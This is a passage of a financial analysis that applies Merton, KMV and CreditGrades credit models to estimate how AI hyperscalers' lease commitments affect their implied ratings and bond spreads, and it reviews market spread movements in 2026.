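Analysts often subtract a company's cash from its debt to get net debt, because the cash could repay some of it. The adjustment is large for these companies. *The Age of AI Disruption*, from Allianz's fund-management business, Allianz Global Investors, put the five hyperscalers' liquid cash and investments at about $350 billion and their expected operating cash flow for 2026 at $725 billion. It considered net leverage low for most of them. The cash figure now looks too low, since Microsoft and Alphabet alone held $319 billion in June 2026.

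Subtracting cash lowers a company's debt in dollars but raises the percentage that uncommenced leases add to it, because the same leases are compared with a smaller number. Microsoft has $128.8 billion of debt and lease liabilities, or $52.0 billion after subtracting its $76.8 billion of cash and short-term investments. Its uncommenced leases add 256 percent to the first figure and 633 percent to the second.

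The percentage is not meaningful for Alphabet, which has no net debt for the leases to increase. Its $242.5 billion in cash and short-term investments exceeds its debt and long-term lease liabilities by about $130 billion, and would still exceed its obligations by about $44 billion if uncommenced leases were included.

That comparison is too generous because it leaves out purchase commitments. Those due within a year equal 83 percent of Alphabet's cash, although the company can pay some of them from the money its business brings in.

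## How did Allianz turn the added debt into lower credit quality?

Allianz put the larger debts into three models that infer a company's default risk from its debt and share price. The implied ratings fell sharply, by two letter grades in Microsoft's case, but the implied credit spreads rose by only about 10 basis points on average. Spreads rose so little because these companies' debts are small relative to their market value, so default stays unlikely even after the debts more than double. The results are good evidence that the firms have less room for error, but weaker evidence that lenders charge them too little.

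### Shares as an option

The oldest of the three models, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1974, treats a company's shares as an option on everything the company owns.

Suppose a company must repay 60 in five years. If its assets are worth 100 then, the shareholders pay the 60 and keep 40. If the assets are worth only 50, the shareholders get nothing and the lenders lose 10. The shareholders in effect hold a call option on the company's assets, which is the right to buy them at a fixed price of 60.

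The lenders have in effect made a safe loan and sold the shareholders a put option, which is the right to hand over the assets instead of paying the debt. The credit spread is their fee for that option. In *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?*, written for the bond manager PIMCO, Karoui applied this reasoning to the AI boom. A risky investment paid for with debt tends to make the shareholders' option more valuable and the lenders' position riskier, which is the same imbalance that worried Allianz.

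An analyst can't look up the market value of a company's assets, because mainly its shares trade. The Merton model works it out from the total value of the shares (E), their volatility (σ_E) and the debt (D), by solving two equations for the asset value (V) and its volatility (σ):

E = V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

σ_E × E = N(d₁) × σ × V

Here T is the number of years until the debt falls due, r is the risk-free interest rate, and N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, with d₁ = [ln(V/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. The first equation is the standard formula for the price of a call option. The second accounts for how debt magnifies swings in a company's share price.

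### Distance-to-default

The next step is to measure how far the assets are from the debt. Distance-to-default is the number of standard deviations by which the assets would have to fall short of their expected path to end up below the debt:

distance-to-default = [ln(V/D) + (μ − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

where μ is the yearly rate at which the assets should grow. The chance of default is N(−distance-to-default).

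Take an invented company with assets of 100, volatility of 35 percent, growth of 4 percent and debt of 3 due in five years. Its distance-to-default is

[ln(100/3) − 0.106] / 0.783 ≈ 4.3.

Now raise the debt by 150 percent, to 7.5, and leave everything else alone:

[ln(100/7.5) − 0.106] / 0.783 ≈ 3.2.

The chance of default within five years rises from about 7 in a million to about 750 in a million. With a safe interest rate of 4 percent, the spread rises from 0.002 to 0.27 basis points. That is more than a hundredfold increase, but it would add only about $270 a year to the company's interest on $10 million of bonds.

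The drop in distance-to-default depends on the factor by which debt grows, not on its starting level. Multiplying this company's debt by 2.5 reduces its distance-to-default by 1.2 standard deviations, whether the debt starts at 3 or at 0.3. A company with very little debt can therefore lose a lot of distance-to-default by taking on an amount that is small relative to its market value.

The result also depends on when the debt is due. If the debt of 7.5 were due in ten years instead of five, the chance of default would be about 1.6 percent and the spread about 4.6 basis points. Merton's model assumes that all debt is due on one date, which poorly describes a data-center lease with payments spread over 15 or 20 years.

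### What KMV and CreditGrades change

KMV, a firm that Moody's bought in 2002, kept Merton's idea but changed two steps. First, it set the default point below total debt, typically at short-term debt plus half of long-term debt, because a company can survive for years with assets worth less than it owes if most of its debt isn't due yet. Second, it replaced the normal distribution with a record of how often companies at a given distance-to-default had failed.

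The second change matters a lot for very safe companies. Under a normal distribution, a company at a distance to default of 4.3 would almost never default, but real companies sometimes collapse because of fraud, lawsuits or other sudden shocks. Allianz calls its version "KMV-inspired", so it may not have used KMV's own default records.

In CreditGrades, a model that the risk-software firm RiskMetrics and three banks published in 2002, a company defaults as soon as its assets fall to a barrier, which averages half of its debt in the standard version. The barrier's exact height is uncertain, so even short-term debt carries some credit spread. Merton's model allows default only when the debt matures, so a company with debt due in year five doesn't default if its assets fall below its debt in year two but recover by the due date.

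With these standard settings, and assuming lenders lose half their money in a default, CreditGrades gives the invented company a spread of about 0.3 basis points after its debt rises, almost the same as Merton's result. For a company this safe, the choice between these two models matters much less than the volatility estimate.

### Do the commitments bring assets with them?

The calculation above added 4.5 of debt and no assets. That is too harsh, since the company will get the use of a data center for its rent. Karoui similarly said that AI investment in general may increase both a company's assets and its debts. Allianz doesn't explain in its summary how it handled this.

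The assumption hardly matters for the invented company. Adding 4.5 to its assets as well as its debt raises the distance-to-default from 3.17 to 3.23. It matters much more for companies with higher debt. Allianz singled out Meta for its high leverage and found that Meta's debt burden roughly quadruples. If a company started with debt of 6.8, the top of the range Allianz reported, quadrupling would bring it to 27.2.

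| Treatment of the added debt | Distance-to-default | Chance of default in five years | Spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.3 | 0.05% | 0.2 |
| Debt rises to 27.2, assets stay at 100 | 1.5 | 6.3% | 33 |
| Assets also rise, to 120.4 | 1.8 | 3.9% | 19 |
| Assets rise and their volatility falls to 29% | 2.3 | 1.2% | 4 |

The last row shows approximately what Merton's two equations give if an analyst enters the larger debt and keeps the same share price and share volatility. A good argument for this method is that investors can read about the leases in the footnotes, so share prices should already reflect them, and share volatility already includes the extra risk that fixed rents create. Adding the leases to debt while keeping the old asset volatility counts some of that risk twice.

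But the last row is probably too optimistic. It counts the new data centers as a steady addition to the company's value, although they would lose value in an AI slump, when the company would need them most. A realistic spread is probably between 4 and 33 basis points. That range is wide for a single company with known debt, and it comes entirely from how the analyst treats the assets.

### Microsoft at A, Meta at Ba

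Before adding the commitments, Allianz found leverage of 0.2 to 6.8 percent, which it considered broadly consistent with ratings of Aaa to A. Meta looked weaker than its official rating because of its leverage, and Oracle and SpaceX looked weaker than theirs because their share prices were volatile.

With the commitments added, Microsoft fell from Aaa to A and Meta from Baa to Ba. Microsoft's fall is consistent with its debt burden roughly quadrupling, which would reduce the distance-to-default of a company with 35 percent volatility by about 1.8 standard deviations over five years. Ratings near the top of the scale all correspond to very small chances of default, so a company can drop several ratings and still be very unlikely to default.

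Meta's result is more alarming because Ba is below investment grade, but the added commitments explain only part of the gap between Ba and Meta's official rating. The models put Meta at Baa before Allianz added any commitments, while rating agencies rated Meta higher. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* reported in mid-2026 that, among the technology companies newly turning to the bond market, only SpaceX and Oracle had ratings of BBB, the equivalent of Baa. The others had ratings in the single-A to double-A range.

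Rating agencies also look directly at cash flow, which these models reflect only through the share price. Meta can pay a lot of rent out of its advertising revenue. The Ba result is better read as a warning that Meta's credit quality is getting worse than as a forecast that agencies will downgrade it to junk.

Allianz described the average fall as "1-2 notches", but it seems to mean letter grades. Its examples were Microsoft's fall from Aaa to A, which is two letter grades, and Meta's from Baa to Ba, which is one. On Moody's scale, Aaa to A is at least four notches (Aa1, Aa2, Aa3, A1) and could be six, while Baa to Ba is at least one and could be five.

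The German-language releases support reading "notches" as letter grades. In them, Allianz Trade wrote that credit quality falls by up to two *Ratingstufen*, or rating steps. Microsoft's fall would exceed that maximum if a step were one notch. Anyone who takes "notches" literally will underestimate the fall in credit quality, since one to two letter grades is usually about three to six notches.

### From the 97th percentile to the 2nd

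Allianz also ranked the eight firms against US companies in general. The strongest was at the 97th percentile, the weakest was at the 2nd, and the average was near the 62nd, which Allianz called "barely better than a median credit".

The average is not very informative because the eight firms differ so much. One looks safer than almost every other US company, while another looks riskier than 98 percent of them. The summary doesn't name either firm. Oracle and SpaceX are the most likely candidates for the riskier one, since Allianz flagged both for volatile shares, but both had investment-grade ratings. A company with that rating would normally rank well above the 2nd percentile if the comparison included many speculative-grade companies, so the models seem to give volatility much more weight than the rating agencies do.

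A tech firm's percentile can also fall while its own debt and volatility stay the same, because other companies move up the ranking if share prices across the rest of the market become calmer.

### Ten basis points on average

Allianz reported that adding commitments equal to 150 percent of debt moved spreads by only about 10 basis points, with large differences between firms. It also found that the average model spread rose sixfold. If both results describe the same calculation, the average rose from about 2 basis points to about 12.

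Even that is far more than the 0.27 basis points in the first illustration, most likely because a few volatile companies account for most of the average. If the invented company had a volatility of 60 percent instead of 35, increasing its debt from 3 to 7.5 would raise its spread from 12 to 63 basis points. Seven companies with 35 percent volatility and one with 60 percent would have an average increase of almost 7 basis points, nearly all of it from the volatile one.

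A 10-basis-point rise in spreads can matter to a bond investor even if it implies little about the risk of default, because it lowers the value of a ten-year bond by roughly 0.8 percent. In *Credit risk relocated, not removed*, a July study of credit markets, Subran, Ye and Hernandez Ortiz estimated that the extra return on investment-grade dollar bonds offered only a thin cushion against a widening of that size. Including the interest that a safe bond would pay, the return could largely absorb a widening of 30 to 50 basis points.

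Allianz then tested a severe repricing in which share prices fall 10 percent, volatility rises by 10 percentage points and debt grows 50 percent. This reduced the firms' distance-to-default by two standard deviations and added about 20 basis points to spreads. So a smaller increase in debt had twice the effect when volatility also rose.

The same shocks have a similar effect on the invented company, cutting its distance-to-default from 4.3 to 2.7 when it starts with debt of 3. Applied separately, the higher volatility lowers the distance by 1.2 standard deviations, the extra debt by 0.5 and the lower share price by only 0.1. Allianz found the same pattern in data from mid-2022, when the firms had far less debt but still looked vulnerable. It concluded that volatility and the time horizon matter more than interest rates or the level of share prices.

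Allianz's claim that AI profits would do little to reduce spreads follows from the same arithmetic. If a company's model spread is 0.27 basis points, becoming safer can't reduce it by more than 0.27 basis points, so good news helps its lenders very little. A rise in volatility can hurt them considerably.

### Do lenders charge too little?

The average CDS price for the eight firms rose from about 22 to about 50 basis points over the year. Allianz compared this with the six-fold increase in its model spreads and concluded that investors had recognized that risk was rising but had underestimated how much. ACREDIA and Allianz Trade therefore expected spreads to widen further.

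This comparison is weak because it uses growth rates. If the model spreads rose from about 2 to about 12 basis points, the market spread of 50 was already about four times the model spread with the commitments included, so by that measure lenders were charging too much.

Structural models usually produce spreads that are too low for safe companies, so they can't easily show whether 50 basis points is too little or too much. The spreads are too low partly because asset values in the basic models never collapse overnight. Real lenders also want to be paid for uncertainty and for holding bonds that may be hard to sell.

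A better test, and the one Allianz recommends watching, is whether the tech firms pay less to borrow than other companies of similar quality. Evidence from before the study is mixed. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* found that the average spread on hyperscaler bonds had risen above that of the global investment-grade index for the first time since 2006. If these firms have slightly better credit quality than the median US company, as Allianz's ranking suggests, a spread slightly above the investment-grade average doesn't look too low. But hyperscaler bonds tend to have longer maturities, which accounts for some of the difference.

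The average also obscures Oracle's greater credit risk. Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt* (2026) described the credit worries as "overwhelmingly an Oracle story". Oracle's CDS price had jumped from below 50 basis points to roughly 200, while bond spreads at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had stayed relatively flat, at or below the average for AA-rated companies.

Those amounts fit Allianz's average well. If Allianz weighted the eight firms equally, a rise in the average from 22 to 50 basis points is a combined rise of 224, and Oracle alone could account for at least 150 of that. The average for the other seven would have risen from a little under 20 to just under 30. This estimate is rough because the dates may not match.

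Financial News' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that CDS prices had also reached records at Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX. In *Big tech, big debt*, European Central Bank (ECB) staff Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) found that spreads on euro bonds from Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had edged up by late August, while other companies' spreads were stable. They also warned that agencies' ratings might depend on assumptions about revenue and leverage that turn out to be wrong.

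Any underpricing is therefore more likely at the firms that still pay AA-type spreads than at Oracle. In the models, Microsoft, for example, is closer to an A-rated company once its commitments count as debt. Whether it should pay a higher spread depends on whether those commitments should count in full.

### Spreads since September

The market has since moved in the direction Allianz expected. On October 15, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that investors were buying protection against defaults by highly indebted companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave.

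CoreWeave, which is not in Allianz's group, fared worst. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quoted an article from The Economist in October, according to which the price of one of CoreWeave's five-year bonds had fallen 16 percent since July. The bond's yield had risen from 10 to 15 percent, and CDS prices implied a chance of more than 60 percent that CoreWeave would fail to service its debts within five years. The true chance is probably lower, since CDS prices tend to overstate it.

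The article also reported that worries about AI debt had spread to the stock market, with the Nasdaq falling back to its mid-May level. Allianz's stress test suggests that the stock market is the most dangerous channel, because nervous investors raise volatility even at companies whose debt hasn't changed.

In November, the ECB found that hyperscaler spreads had widened relative to corporate bond spreads, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The ECB expected leverage and ratings to worsen if earnings disappointed, as debt for the AI buildout gradually reached the companies' balance sheets. Allianz makes a similar argument, though the ECB made its version conditional on poor earnings.

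The volume of new bonds can widen spreads regardless of the risk of default, so wider spreads don't prove that the earlier ones were too low. BIS had already linked that volume to rising CDS prices. In July, the Japanese bank MUFG's *Key Drivers of the Widening in Big Tech USD Credit* (2026) listed record volumes and the unexpected timing of deals among the causes of wider spreads. ECB president Lagarde (2026) told members of the European Parliament on November 6 that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros.

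The Federal Reserve found that advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023, as Lichtenberg reported. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*, Baird-Remba (2026) reported that credit strategists complained that companies gave investors too little warning of their bond sales. BNP Paribas expected hyperscalers to sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. The bank also forecast that oversupply would widen dollar investment-grade spreads by 7 basis points by the end of 2026, not much less than the 10 that Allianz attributed to the commitments.

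The effects of bond supply and credit risk on spreads are hard to separate, because the companies are selling bonds to pay for the same buildout that produced the commitments. If spreads fell once bond sales slowed, even as commitments kept growing, supply would probably have been the main reason they widened, but if spreads stayed wide, investors would probably have come to see the companies as riskier.

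Investors are probably aware of the problem. In the Fed's survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. Investors could still be charging too little for the risk, especially if they underestimate how closely the risks are connected. The ECB found that the hyperscalers' growing share of euro bonds strengthens the link between euro credit spreads and US share prices, so an investor who owns both euro bonds and US shares may be less diversified than it appears.
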